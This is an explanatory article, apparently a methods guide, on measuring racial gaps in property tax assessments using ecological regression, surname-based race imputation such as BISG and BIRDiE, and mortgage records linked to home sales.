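Ecological regression, which Goodman described in 1953, gives a single estimate. The auditor fits a line to the area averages and reads off the estimated rate for Black owners where the Black share is 100 per cent, and for other owners where it is 0 per cent. In the example county, the estimates are 40 per cent for Black owners and 20 per cent for others, a gap of 20 points.

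This is right if neither group's average outcome varies with an area's composition.

Most counties have few block groups at either extreme, so the auditor also has to extend the line beyond most of the data. One unusual area can then move the line a long way. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which the true rate for one group was 51 per cent, and regression estimated it almost perfectly. They then added a precinct where that group made up 90 per cent of voters and behaved differently. The true rate rose to 53 per cent, but the estimate was more than 40 points too high.

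Regression can also give impossible rates, such as −2 per cent. In 1997 the political scientist Gary King published a method that prevents this by combining regression with Duncan and Davis's bounds. In the block group with 40 Black owners and 30 over-assessed homes, the rates for Black and other owners could be 0 and 50 per cent, 75 and 0 per cent, or any pair on the straight line between them. Every other block group has its own line of possible pairs.

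King's method assumes that the true pairs for all areas come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100 per cent. It has three steps:

1. Use all the lines together to estimate the distribution's centre, its spread and how closely the two groups' rates move together.
2. For each area, use that distribution to find the likeliest stretch of the area's own line, and take its average as the estimate for the area.
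3. Average the areas' estimates, weighting each by the number of Black owners who live there.

The method gives an estimate for every block group as well as for the county. But Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that it needs the same condition as Goodman's regression, because it uses the same distribution for all areas, whatever their Black share. It also works only for yes-or-no outcomes, so an auditor could use it to estimate the share of homes over-assessed by more than 10 per cent but not an average change in dollars.

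### What covariates add

McCartan and Kuriwaki use air pollution to show how strong the condition is. Without further data, the condition would mean that low-income residents of Los Angeles and of rural Montana breathe equally polluted air, on average.

Covariates, meaning other measured features of an area, make the condition easier to meet. Each group's outcome may now vary with the covariates, as long as it doesn't vary with composition among areas whose covariates are the same. Suppose the over-assessment rates in the two mixed areas of the example county are 20 and 40 per cent instead of 30 per cent each, because one of them lies under a flight path, as does the all-Black area:

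| | Black share of owners | Homes over-assessed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | 0% | 20% |
| Quiet | 50% | 20% |
| Noisy | 50% | 40% |
| Noisy | 100% | 40% |

Plain regression still gives a gap of 20 points. But the two quiet areas have the same rate despite their different Black shares, and the same is true of the two noisy areas. The auditor should therefore predict 20 per cent for any owner in a quiet area and 40 per cent for any owner in a noisy one. Three-quarters of Black owners live in the noisy areas under the flight path, compared with a quarter of other owners, so the average prediction is 35 per cent for Black owners and 25 per cent for others, a gap of 10 points.

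With many areas and covariates, the auditor does the same thing by regression. The model multiplies each covariate by each group's share, so that noise, for instance, can affect Black and other owners differently. The auditor uses the model to predict each area's outcome as if all its owners were Black, then averages these predictions, weighting each area by its actual number of Black owners. The same steps give the figure for other owners.

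### Tests against known answers

McCartan and Kuriwaki first tested these methods on 1,000 simulated data sets of 500 areas each, in which three covariates affected both an area's composition and its outcomes. Without adjustment for the covariates, Goodman's 95 per cent intervals contained the true answer only 31 per cent of the time, and King's 22 per cent. With adjustment, the figures rose to 86 and 74 per cent. Their own new method, which adds a correction for errors in the regression, reached 99 per cent.

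In that test, the researchers knew which covariates mattered because they had created the data. When they tested the method on party registration in 1,759 precincts around Miami, they instead had good local knowledge, including that Cuban Americans there are much more Republican than other Hispanic voters. Plain regression overestimated Republican registration by 9 points among both white and Hispanic voters, and gave negative estimates for Black and Asian voters. The new method, using the Cuban share of Hispanic residents and many other covariates, was off by 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters.

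The same researchers' test on North Carolina's voter register was less encouraging. These are the percentages of each group registered as Democrats, according to the register and to four methods:

| | White voters | Black voters | White–Black gap | Hispanic voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register | 19.5 | 73.8 | 54.3 | 33.2 |
| Goodman's regression | 17.5 | 84.8 | 67.3 | 8.1 |
| King's method | 13.8 | 85.8 | 72.0 | 85.9 |
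| Count model | 17.8 | 83.3 | 65.5 | 12.3 |
| New method with covariates | 17.6 | 84.2 | 66.6 | 28.7 |

The count model extends the approach to more than two outcomes by modelling numbers of voters instead of percentages, but it proved sensitive to how the outcomes were grouped. When Kuriwaki and McCartan counted Libertarians, who were 0.6 per cent of voters, as a separate category, the model's estimate for Black voters fell from 83 to 42 per cent.

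All four methods overstated the gap between white and Black voters, by 11 to 18 points. Black voters in mostly Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the end of the line that represents Black voters. The methods therefore treated the most Democratic Black voters as typical. Contextual reinforcement, in which the owner gap and neighbourhood effect (or their voting equivalents) have the same sign, should produce this error.

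The new method's estimate of the gap was less than a point better than plain regression's, so the covariates helped less than the comparison with King's method implies. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest that once they had accounted for distance from a city, precincts' racial make-up varied too little for the covariates to help much.

Estimates can be far off when a group is a small share of every area. No precinct was more than 27 per cent Hispanic, so both methods had to extrapolate far beyond the data to produce figures for Hispanic voters. King's method was 53 points too high and Goodman's regression was 25 points too low.

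With the 2020 ballot records, the methods tended to underestimate how many people had split their votes between the parties, which again made the groups look more different than they were. The typical error with plain regression was 3.4 points, while only 5.2 per cent of major-party presidential voters had split their votes this way.

### From votes to home values

The arithmetic is the same for homes as for votes, and the estimates are biased in the same way when a group's outcome varies with an area's composition. There is strong reason to expect such variation in home valuations, because location is one of a valuation system's main inputs. In a 2018 survey of assessors, cited by Smith and colleagues, only a third to a half had used detailed location or neighbourhood data, so errors shared by a whole neighbourhood are probably common. Goodman's condition fails if these errors are related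 to the Black share of owners.

These errors can also grow or shrink while the valuation method stays the same. In Cook County's southern suburbs, Liu found that prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. Assessments stayed fixed between revaluations, so assessment ratios fell fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods. An auditor there should include recent price growth as a covariate and avoid combining years.

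The size and direction of the errors in the voting tests don't carry over to home valuations. Black and white voters in the same precinct often vote very differently, but an automated model with no data on owners usually treats neighbours' homes much alike. For a model's own output, an average owner gap of zero may be a better first guess than a neighbourhood effect of zero. It is still a guess, especially for final tax bills, which also depend on appeals.

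Regression overstated the gap in North Carolina, but an auditor cannot assume it will do so elsewhere, because the owner gap and the neighbourhood effect may have opposite signs.

The data also differ. The researchers had an exact count of each racial group in each precinct from North Carolina's register, while a housing auditor often has only a survey estimate that may include tenants. But the auditor can see each home's valuation, whereas an election analyst usually has only vote totals.

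### Adding a small survey

A survey can directly measure the missing number, the average owner gap. Greiner and Quinn (2010), in *Exit Polling and Racial Bloc Voting*, tested how much a survey adds to area data by simulating elections in districts with Black, white and Hispanic voters. In one set of simulations, white voters' support for the Republican fell from about 70 per cent in precincts that were 20 per cent Hispanic to 55 per cent in those that were 80 per cent Hispanic. This biased the estimates of how Hispanic voters had voted.

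With area data alone, intervals meant to contain the true answer 95 per cent of the time did so about 68 per cent of the time. Adding the survey raised this to about 85 per cent and reduced the typical error by 30 to 60 per cent. Intervals from the survey alone contained the true answer about 7 percentage points more often than the combined ones, but the survey-only estimates had a much larger typical error.

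The survey couldn't fully correct a severe bias. When white support for the Republican ranged from about 90 to 30 per cent, no estimate that used area data had reliable intervals. If precincts were also racially mixed, the survey alone was more accurate than the survey and area data combined. Greiner and Quinn designed this case to be unrealistically harsh, and they still recommend combining the two unless a researcher has reason to expect such a strong bias.

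They also found that concentrating the survey in racially mixed precincts gave typical errors 20 to 30 per cent smaller than concentrating it in uniform ones, at least when there was some bias. In a block group where 95 per cent of owners are Black, the bounds already show roughly how Black owners fared, so interviews there add little.

A housing survey could be simpler than an exit poll because the county already has each home's valuation, so owners would need to report only their race or income. Suppose 250 Black owners and 250 other owners reply from the same mixed block groups, and changes in assessments within a block group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The survey would measure the owner gap to within about 2.6 points. If it found an owner gap of +2 points where the area slope was −10 and S was 0.5, the overall gap would be 0.5 × −10 + 0.5 × 2, or −4 points. That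 figure would have a margin of about 1.3 points from the survey, plus the uncertainty in the slope.

People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. In Greiner and Quinn's 2008 exit poll in Boston, about 57 per cent of the voters approached took part. A housing auditor can at least check whether the homes of owners who replied had the same average valuation change as other homes on the same streets.

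### Reporting a result from area data

An auditor should start with the bounds, since they show what the data establish without further assumptions. For the example county, before adding any data on noise, the auditor would report that the county over-assessed between 20 and 50 per cent of Black owners and between 10 and 40 per cent of other owners. The auditor should also state that these figures don't show which group fared worse. If the outcome is in dollars, the auditor should give the range they assumed and explain why they chose it.

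The auditor can then add an assumption about direction and give the evidence for it. If appeal records and earlier studies suggest that the owner gap and neighbourhood effect have the same sign, the auditor can assume that they do, which puts the gap between 10 and 20 points. Without such evidence, the auditor should leave the bounds as they are.

An auditor who reports a single figure should state its assumption in the same sentence, as in "the gap is 20 points if Black owners' over-assessment rate is the same in every area and other owners' rate is too." The auditor should also check the figure against the bounds, because if it falls outside them, something is wrong, usually the assumption.

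Finally, the auditor should vary the assumption and report what happens. The formula for the overall gap makes this easy:

| Assumed average owner gap | Overall gap |
| --- | --- |
| −20 points | 0 |
| −10 points | +5 points |
| 0 | +10 points |
| +10 points | +15 points |
| +20 points | +20 points |

The first row is the most informative. Black owners could be no worse off overall only if, in mixed areas, the county over-assessed them 20 percentage points less often than their neighbours. A reader who finds that implausible can accept that there is a gap without accepting any particular estimate of its size.

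For a regression with covariates, McCartan and Kuriwaki provide a similar check, which limits the bias that a missing covariate could cause:

size of bias ≤ r × k × C₁ × C₂

The auditor can calculate k from the data and set r, a correlation, to its maximum of 1 for the worst case. C₁ measures how much of the unexplained variation in outcomes the missing covariate would account for, and C₂ rises with how closely that covariate tracks the areas' composition. To choose realistic values for C₁ and C₂, the auditor can leave out each known covariate in turn and measure its strength.

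These comparisons are better for judging whether a gap exists than how large it is. In North Carolina, leaving out any one of the known covariates added less than 10 points of bias, far too little to eliminate a gap of more than 60 points. Kuriwaki and McCartan were right to remain confident that Black and white voters differed. But the estimate was about 12 points too high, a larger error than leaving out any one of those covariates would have led them to expect.

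## Estimating owners' race from names and addresses

A county's property file usually gives the owner's name and address, and both are clues to race. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses them to estimate each owner's race. Health researchers developed the method, and US regulators later used it to check lenders that are not allowed to ask borrowers their race. It helped support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics complained that it exaggerated racial disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) examined why it might do so in *Fairness Under Unawareness* and found that it can either overstate or understate disparities.

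### How BISG works

The auditor starts with a Census Bureau table that gives the racial make-up of everyone in the country with a particular surname. Suppose 40 per cent of people with the owner's surname are Black. The auditor then adjusts that figure for the address, using Bayes' rule:

probability of being Black = (surname share × area rate for Black people) ÷ (the same product, added up over all racial groups)

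The area rate for a group is the fraction of the country's members of that group who live in the owner's block group. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two groups, with 40 million Black residents in the country and 280 million others. Here is the calculation for two owners with the same surname, in block groups of 1,000 residents each:

| | Block group A | Block group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
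| Black residents | 700 | 50 |
| Area rate, per million Black people | 17.5 | 1.25 |
| Area rate, per million other people | 1.07 | 3.39 |
| 0.40 × rate for Black people | 7.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 × rate for other people | 0.64 | 2.04 |
| Probability that the owner is Black | 92% | 20% |

The surname alone gave 40 per cent for both owners, so the whole difference between 92 and 20 per cent comes from the address. In block group A, even an owner with a surname whose bearers are only 10 per cent Black nationally gets a 64 per cent probability of being Black. An auditor who assigns each owner the most likely race would therefore label nearly everyone in block group A as Black, and would again be comparing neighbourhoods. Liu's check in Cook County avoided this by using surnames without addresses, which made the guess about each seller's race cruder.

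A common variant, BIFSG, also multiplies by how common the owner's first name is in each group. Both versions assume that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where a person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that this assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other. It can also fail when racial categories are broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a higher income.

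The census tables also need to cover the same group as the audit, which is homeowners. They usually count all residents, so if most Black residents of block group A rent their homes, the 92 per cent estimate is too high for an owner.

### Why good predictions can give a wrong disparity

McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on North Carolina's voter register. With block-level data, the race with the highest estimated probability was correct for 79.6 per cent of voters. Labelling every voter white would have been correct for 71.1 per cent.

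Error rates also differ between racial groups. In Xin and colleagues' sample of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, 26 per cent of the people BIFSG labelled as Black had reported another race. BIFSG mislabelled 35 per cent of the voters who had reported being Black, nearly all of them as white.

Better predictions would help, but even perfect probabilities don't guarantee the right disparity. Suppose 100 owners each have an 80 per cent probability of being Black, and exactly 80 of them are. Another 100 owners each have a 20 per cent probability, and exactly 20 are. The auditor wants to know how much more often the county over-assesses Black owners, and can use the probabilities in three ways:

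- **Likeliest race:** label the owners at 80 per cent as Black and the rest as other, then compare the two sets.
- **Weighting:** count each owner partly in both groups, so that an owner at 80 per cent adds 0.8 of a person to the Black average and 0.2 to the other.
- **Regression:** fit a line to outcomes against probability, and read off the difference between 0 and 100 per cent.

The table shows the results for four invented counties. The over-assessment rates are percentages, listed with Black owners first and other owners second, and the gaps are in percentage points.

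| What affects over-assessment | Rates among owners at 80% | Rates among owners at 20% | True gap | Likeliest race | Weighting | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place only | 40, 40 | 20, 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 33 |
| Race only | 40, 20 | 40, 20 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 20 |
| Both, in the same direction | 40, 30 | 30, 20 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 27 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 35, 45 | 15, 25 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 23 |

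Labelling each owner with their most likely race can overstate or understate the gap. In the third county, it gives exactly the right gap, but only because two errors happen to cancel.

Weighting estimates the gap correctly if Black and other owners with the same estimated probability of being Black fare alike. If the Black owners fare worse, weighting understates the gap because it attributes part of their bad outcomes to other owners. Regression is correct if owners of the same race fare alike whatever their probability. It overstates the gap if Black owners with high probabilities fare worse than Black owners with low ones, which is likely when the high probabilities come from living in an over-assessed neighbourhood.

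This is the same ecological inference problem, with each owner's probability in place of the neighbourhood share. The earlier formula for the overall gap still holds if the regression estimate replaces the area slope and the gap between owners with the same probability replaces the gap between neighbours. S is now the variance of the probabilities divided by p(1 − p), which is 0.36 in the example. The weighting estimate is always S times the regression estimate, so a higher S brings the two closer together. Adding surnames to addresses usually raises S because surnames help distinguish some neighbours of different races. The two estimates would be equal only if every probability were 0 or 100 per cent.

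### When two estimates bracket the truth

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) shows that the true gap lies between the weighting and regression estimates when two associations have the same sign. The first is between outcomes and race among people with the same probability, and the second is between outcomes and probability among people of the same race. Weighting gives the lower bound and regression the upper bound if both associations are positive, and the reverse if both are negative. In the last county in the table, the signs differ, and the true gap of 2 points lies outside the range of 8 to 23.

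*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies bounds of this kind to Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits. The IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race when it selects returns, yet it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range is wide, but even its low end is a large disparity, so the conclusion doesn't depend on picking one estimate.

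A housing auditor might get a less informative range, such as 1 to 9 points for over-assessment. That would show that a gap exists but not whether it is large enough to deserve a county's attention. The auditor would also need evidence about the two signs, which the imputed data can't supply.

### What happened with mortgages and insurance

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in HMDA data. The public data have no names, so the researchers used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the probabilities of the applicant's race. Assigning each applicant the most likely race overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by the probabilities understated them.

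The labelling results also depended on how probable a race had to be before the researchers assigned it. Raising this threshold from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of applicants they had to leave out from 6.5 to 63 per cent, and generally made the overstatement worse. The Black applicants who remained at a high threshold were mainly those in mostly Black tracts, who had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere. The error was smaller at 50 per cent because two biases partly offset each other, so it isn't a reason to prefer that threshold.

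Xin and colleagues studied a case closer to an automated valuation, which may use a home's location without any data on its owner. They gave each North Carolina voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code, so nothing else about the voter could affect the figure. The average premium was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters when they used self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when they used each voter's most likely race.

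Mislabelling alone would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, because it puts many white voters into the Black group. But people whom BIFSG labels as Black are concentrated in ZIP codes with many Black residents, where premiums were higher, and in this case that more than offset the shrinkage. Adjusting for age, gender, and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment lowered both gaps, but they still differed, at $1.74 and $2.27.

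Weighting would probably have done better here. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unbiased when the outcome depends only on information that also went into the race probabilities. An auditor could therefore use weighting to study a valuation model's output, such as the change in assessed value when a county replaces its model. The probabilities would have to account for the house features that the model uses as well as the address, because Black owners and other owners on the same street may have different kinds of houses.

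The argument doesn't apply to assessment ratios, because a ratio also depends on the sale price, which could differ between Black and other owners with the same surname in the same block group.

### Comparing surnames within an area

Weighting requires that race makes no difference to the outcome once name and place are fixed. McCartan and colleagues propose assuming instead that the surname makes no difference once race, place and any other observed traits are fixed. This allows race itself to have any effect on the outcome. Among white owners in one block group, for example, those named Smith should be over-assessed as often as those named Thomas.

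Suppose that in one block group the county over-assesses 38 per cent of owners with a surname that gives a 90 per cent probability of being Black, and 26 per cent of owners with a surname that gives 30 per cent. If the surname has no effect of its own, then:

0.9 × Black rate + 0.1 × other rate = 38

0.3 × Black rate + 0.7 × other rate = 26

The only solution is 40 per cent for Black owners and 20 per cent for others. Each further surname in the same area adds an equation and no unknowns, whereas comparing areas could never give a unique solution this way because each new area added two unknowns.

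Real block groups have too few owners per surname for this to work well alone, and solving the equations directly can give rates below 0 or above 100 per cent. The researchers' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), keeps the rates within those limits. Its fuller version also uses data from the other areas when estimating rates for areas with little data. The auditor then averages the areas' rates for Black owners, weighting each area by its share of all Black owners, and does the same for other owners.

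McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a sample of a million voters from North Carolina's voter register by estimating how much more likely Black voters were than white voters to be registered as Democrats.

| Method | Estimated gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Self-reported race | 54.6 |
| Weighting | 24.1 |
| Likeliest race | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, separate rates for each area | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, areas sharing information | 48.5 |

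BIRDiE's error was about 80 per cent smaller than weighting's. Its estimate of the gap was still off by 6 points, which is not negligible, but the ecological methods that other researchers tried on the same state's register overstated the gap by 11 to 18 points. Calculating the probabilities from census blocks instead of whole counties made little difference to any method's accuracy.

The researchers also applied BIRDiE to 17 million federal tax returns from 2019 and estimated that 10.6 per cent of white filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction, compared with 6.5 per cent of Black filers and 4.6 per cent of Hispanic filers. Nobody can check those figures directly, because tax returns don't record race. BIRDiE works with categorical outcomes, so the researchers sorted the dollar amounts into bands. A housing auditor would have to do the same with changes in assessed value.

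The surname assumption can fail in housing because staff who handle appeals see names and may react to them. O'Hollaren's 2025 dissertation at the RAND School of Public Policy, *Neighborhood Change, Housing Market Dynamics, and Racial Inequality in Property Taxes*, describes an experiment in which Holz and colleagues emailed officials in 411 counties to ask how to appeal an assessment. Emails signed with typically Black names were 8 percentage points less likely to get a reply than those signed with typically white names. If two Black owners on the same street get different help because only one has a name that officials associate with Black people, the name affects the outcome directly.

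Surnames can also track differences within a racial group, such as when a family came to the country and how much wealth it has built up. McCartan and colleagues checked for this by sorting surnames into nine groups, based largely on where families had come from, and adding the groups to the model. The estimated rates of party registration changed by 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 points at most. This suggests this is a small problem for estimates of party registration in North Carolina, but family background may matter more for the age and condition of people's houses.

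### Imputed and self-reported race in property assessments

O'Hollaren used home sales from 2004 to 2015 in most of the country to compare results based on reported race with results based on imputed race, the comparison a property tax auditor most needs. For about 1.36 million sales, O'Hollaren used HMDA data on the race the seller had reported when buying the home with a mortgage. For nearly 20 million sales, O'Hollaren imputed race with BIFSG and used the probabilities as weights. Both analyses compared assessment ratios among homes in the same taxing jurisdiction, after adjusting for the year of sale.

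O'Hollaren then ran the analysis with imputed race on almost exactly the same sales that had self-reported race. The figures are the approximate percentages by which each group's ratios exceeded those of white owners.

| Owners | Self-reported race, 1.36 million sales | Imputed race, nearly the same sales | Imputed race, 20 million sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 14.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Latino | 8.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
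| Asian and Pacific Islander | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

All the differences are in the same direction, and O'Hollaren reasonably concludes that Black and Latino owners face higher effective tax rates whichever measure one uses. The sizes of the gaps, however, depend on both imputation and the sample. The Black–white gap falls from 14.0 in the first column to 8.4 in the last, but imputation accounts for only 2.0 of those 5.6 points, and the change of sample accounts for the other 3.6. For Latino owners, imputation accounts for 4.0 points of the 4.7-point change.

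The samples differ because the self-reported one includes only homes that sold at least twice and whose owners took out a mortgage and disclosed their race. In O'Hollaren's data, buyers who withheld their race paid about $64,000 more for their homes than those who gave it. It isn't clear which sample gives the better answer for homeowners in general.

O'Hollaren attributes part of the shortfall to attenuation, the tendency of random errors in a measure to shrink its estimated effect. Attenuation can't be the only cause, since the estimate for Asian and Pacific Islander owners doubled. One would also expect weighting to produce the result for Black and Latino owners if they have higher ratios than white neighbours with similar names. O'Hollaren treats the drop from 14.0 to 12.0 as statistically insignificant because the confidence intervals overlap. But the two estimates share much of their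 random error because they come from nearly the same sales, and a direct test might have found the difference significant.

The Latino result shows why imputation should not be judged by how well it predicts alone. O'Hollaren scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen member of a group got a higher probability of belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Latino owners had the best score of any group, 0.94, yet imputation halved their estimated gap. The score for American Indian and Alaska Native owners was only 0.63, so an auditor should put little weight on imputed results for them.

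### Incomes and individual owners

Auditors can use names to help estimate owners' race, but not their income. The surname tables list race but not income, and two people called Johnson in the same block group can have very different salaries. If an auditor imputes each owner's race but uses the block group's median household income, only the race data are estimates for individual owners.

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) can't establish a particular owner's race. Of every 100 owners given a 92 per cent probability of being Black, about 8 aren't Black, and their names and addresses don't show which ones. An owner who says that a county over-assessed her because she is Black gains nothing from a BISG score, since she already knows her race and the score doesn't show why the county valued her home as it did. Records for company-owned homes often contain no usable name, and a couple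 with different surnames may get two conflicting sets of probabilities.

McCartan and colleagues advise caution about releasing improved predictions of individuals' race. An auditor can publish estimates for groups without releasing each homeowner's probable race.

### Checks to publish with an imputed result

An auditor should say which name and census tables were used to estimate the race probabilities, whether the area figures count owners or all residents, and how many homes were excluded because they lacked a usable name or address. Repeating the analysis with surnames alone also helps. If the disparity nearly disappears, much of it may have come from addresses, but it may also have shrunk because surnames alone are a weaker measure of race.

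The probabilities need to be calibrated, which McCartan and colleagues consider more important than how often the most likely race is correct. Among owners whose estimated probability of being Black averages 65 per cent, about 65 in 100 should be Black. The auditor should check this separately in mostly Black and mostly white block groups, because Xin and colleagues found that errors varied with the racial make-up of ZIP codes. Probabilities that are too high in some areas and too low in others can be accurate on average and still distort a comparison between owners.

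More detailed data won't necessarily fix poor calibration. In North Carolina, using census blocks instead of tracts raised the share of correct labels from 78.5 to 79.6 per cent, but the probabilities scored slightly worse overall, probably because census errors matter more in small areas. Adding first names can make individual predictions sharper but the independence assumption less believable.

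The auditor should publish the weighting, regression and BIRDiE estimates side by side and state the assumption behind each. If some estimates show a gap and others don't, reporting only the preferred one hides the main uncertainty.

An auditor still needs a sample of owners in the same market who have reported their own race, which could come from a small random survey. Results from North Carolina voters may not carry over to Chicago homeowners, because the two groups have different surnames and Chicago is segregated differently. With the sample, the auditor can run the audit twice on the same homes, once with self-reported race and once with imputed race, and publish both results. The sample would also show whether Black owners fare worse than other owners with the same estimated probability of being Black, and whether owners of the same race fare worse as that probability rises. The directions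 of these two relationships determine whether the weighting and regression estimates bracket the true gap in that county.

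## Linking homes to records of their owners

Mortgage applications record many US homeowners' self-reported race. A researcher who joins those applications to property, sale and valuation records can compare Black and white owners without guessing anyone's race from a name or an address. The most useful comparison is between owners in the same block group, because they share the neighbourhood and any errors the valuation system makes about it.

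### Comparing owners in the same block group

For property tax, the researcher fits this equation to homes that sold:

log(assessed value) − log(sale price) = block-group effect for that year + b × (1 if the owner is Black, 0 if white) + error

The left side is the logarithm of the assessment ratio, so b is roughly the percentage difference between Black and white owners' ratios. The block-group effect, which statisticians call a fixed effect, is a separate constant for each block group in each year. It accounts for anything that raises or lowers every ratio there, such as road noise that the assessor ignored, even if the researcher has no data on the road.

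Take two block groups with four sales each:

| | Black owners | White owners | Average ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block group A | 3 homes at 1.20 | 1 home at 1.14 | 1.185 |
| Block group B | 1 home at 1.02 | 3 homes at 0.96 | 0.975 |

Across all eight homes, the average ratio is 1.155 for Black owners and 1.005 for white owners, a gap of 15 points. A line through the two block-group averages has a slope of 42 points. The regression with fixed effects subtracts each block group's average from its homes' ratios, which removes the difference between A and B. Its estimate of b is therefore 6 points, the gap between Black and white owners in each block group.

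Evenly mixed block groups get the most weight in both b and the average owner gap used in the earlier formula for the overall gap, so a researcher can put b directly into that formula.

The method needs many sales in mixed areas. If ratios within a block group typically vary by about 25 per cent, 2,000 sales split evenly between Black and white owners in mixed block groups would be enough to estimate b to within about 2 points. With 200 sales, the margin would be about 7 points, too wide to detect the gap in the example.

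Fixed effects remove the neighbourhood effect, but b still includes every other reason why neighbours' ratios differ, such as unequal appeals or leaking roofs, so it measures a gap without showing that anyone discriminated.

### The gap in property assessments

Avenancio-León and Howard ran this regression on nearly seven million home sales from 2005 to 2016. They matched property records to HMDA loans by year, census tract, lender, and loan amount rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. They left out California, where a 1978 law tightly limits assessments.

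A match gives the race of the person who bought the home with that loan. But the assessment ratio at a sale applies to the seller, who owned the home when the assessor valued it. The researchers therefore carried the buyer's race forward until the home sold again. If a Black buyer took out a mortgage in 2006 and sold in 2013, the 2013 ratio counts as a Black owner's, regardless of who bought the home that year. When an owner refinanced, the researchers also carried the race backward, since the same person already owned the home before the new loan.

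They first compared homes in the same taxing jurisdiction, meaning homes taxed by exactly the same set of local governments, and then narrowed the comparison. The table shows how far each group's ratios exceeded those of white owners, according to the paper's July 2021 manuscript. The abstract of the 2022 article reports the same overall range.

| Homes compared | Black owners | Black or Hispanic owners |
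| --- | --- | --- |
| Same taxing jurisdiction and year | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Same tract as well | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| Same block group as well | 5.9% | 4.9% |

A little over half of each gap therefore lies between block groups, and the rest lies within them. The standard error of the 5.9 per cent estimate is 0.2 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

Another of their regressions, which includes both the owner's race and the tract's share of Black residents but no tract fixed effects, shows how badly area data alone could have misled an auditor. In tracts with the same share of Black residents, Black owners' ratios were 7.9 per cent higher. For owners of the same race, the logarithm of the ratio was 0.30 higher in an all-Black tract than in one with no Black residents. A line fitted to tract averages would combine the two effects and have a slope of roughly 0.30 to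 0.38, depending on how closely the Black share of residents follows that of owners. An auditor who read that slope as the difference between Black and white owners would overstate the true gap by a factor of two to three.

The 7.9 per cent figure is also higher than the 6.4 per cent found within tracts. Adjusting for an area's Black share is therefore not as good as comparing owners in the same area, because two tracts with equal Black shares can still differ in ways that affect their ratios.

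The gap varies widely by county and year. Of the 671 counties with enough sales to study, Black owners had significantly higher ratios in 391 and significantly lower ones in eight. The national gap was 3 per cent in 2005, 19 per cent in 2009 and 11 per cent in 2016. It jumped in 2008, probably because prices fell furthest in minority neighbourhoods while assessments lagged behind. The 12.7 per cent figure therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a particular county's assessments in 2026.

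### Possible reasons for the gap between neighbours

An owner's ratio can be high because the assessment is too high or because the home sold cheaply. To test whether low sale prices were the cause, Avenancio-León and Howard took homes that had sold at least twice and used local price trends to predict the second price from the first. Relative to white sellers in the same block group, Black sellers received 2.2 per cent more than predicted. This is evidence against the idea that buyers underpay Black sellers, or that Black owners' homes deteriorate faster than their neighbours'.

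However, the test would miss a defect that was there at both sales. Suppose Black buyers tend to buy the houses on a street that have old wiring and damp basements. Those houses sell for less both times, so the second price matches the prediction, but an assessor who never goes inside values them like the others. Their owners are then overtaxed, and the remedy is better data on houses, not a better appeals process.

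When the researchers compared homes with the same combination of size, age, bathrooms and other recorded features that assessors see, the overall gap for Black owners fell only from 12.0 to 11.9 per cent in the sample with complete data.

They had direct evidence on appeals only for Cook County, where they matched records from 2002 to 2015 to individual homes. Here are the differences between Black and white owners in the same block group and year:

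| | County average | Black owners compared with white neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appealed in a given year | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower |
| Won, among those who appealed | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Reduction, among those who won | 12.0% | 0.5 points smaller |

Together these differences add about 0.2 per cent a year to Black owners' assessments relative to their neighbours'. Multiplying the figures in the table suggests that about half of that comes from Black owners filing fewer appeals.

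The county's gap between Black and white neighbours was 5.2 per cent. Avenancio-León and Howard multiply a yearly disadvantage of 0.2 points by the 14 years that a typical owner stays, and conclude that appeals could explain about half of the gap. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the estimate is probably too high. It assumes that each year's disadvantage lasts until the owner sells, but Cook County revalues homes every three years, and a new valuation can cancel earlier reductions. If reductions lasted only until the next revaluation, appeals would explain at most 0.6 points, or about an eighth of the gap.

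There is some evidence that the disadvantage builds up. In a 2020 draft of their paper, Avenancio-León and Howard found that the same home's assessment grew faster while a Black or Hispanic owner held it. Because the comparison holds the house and its location fixed, the faster growth is hard to attribute to permanent defects. The comparison doesn't show that appeals were the cause.

Liu found that successful appeals won somewhat larger reductions in the county's minority areas, while the table shows smaller reductions for Black owners. Both can be true because Liu compared areas rather than neighbours, and studied different years.

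### How much a block-group reform could fix

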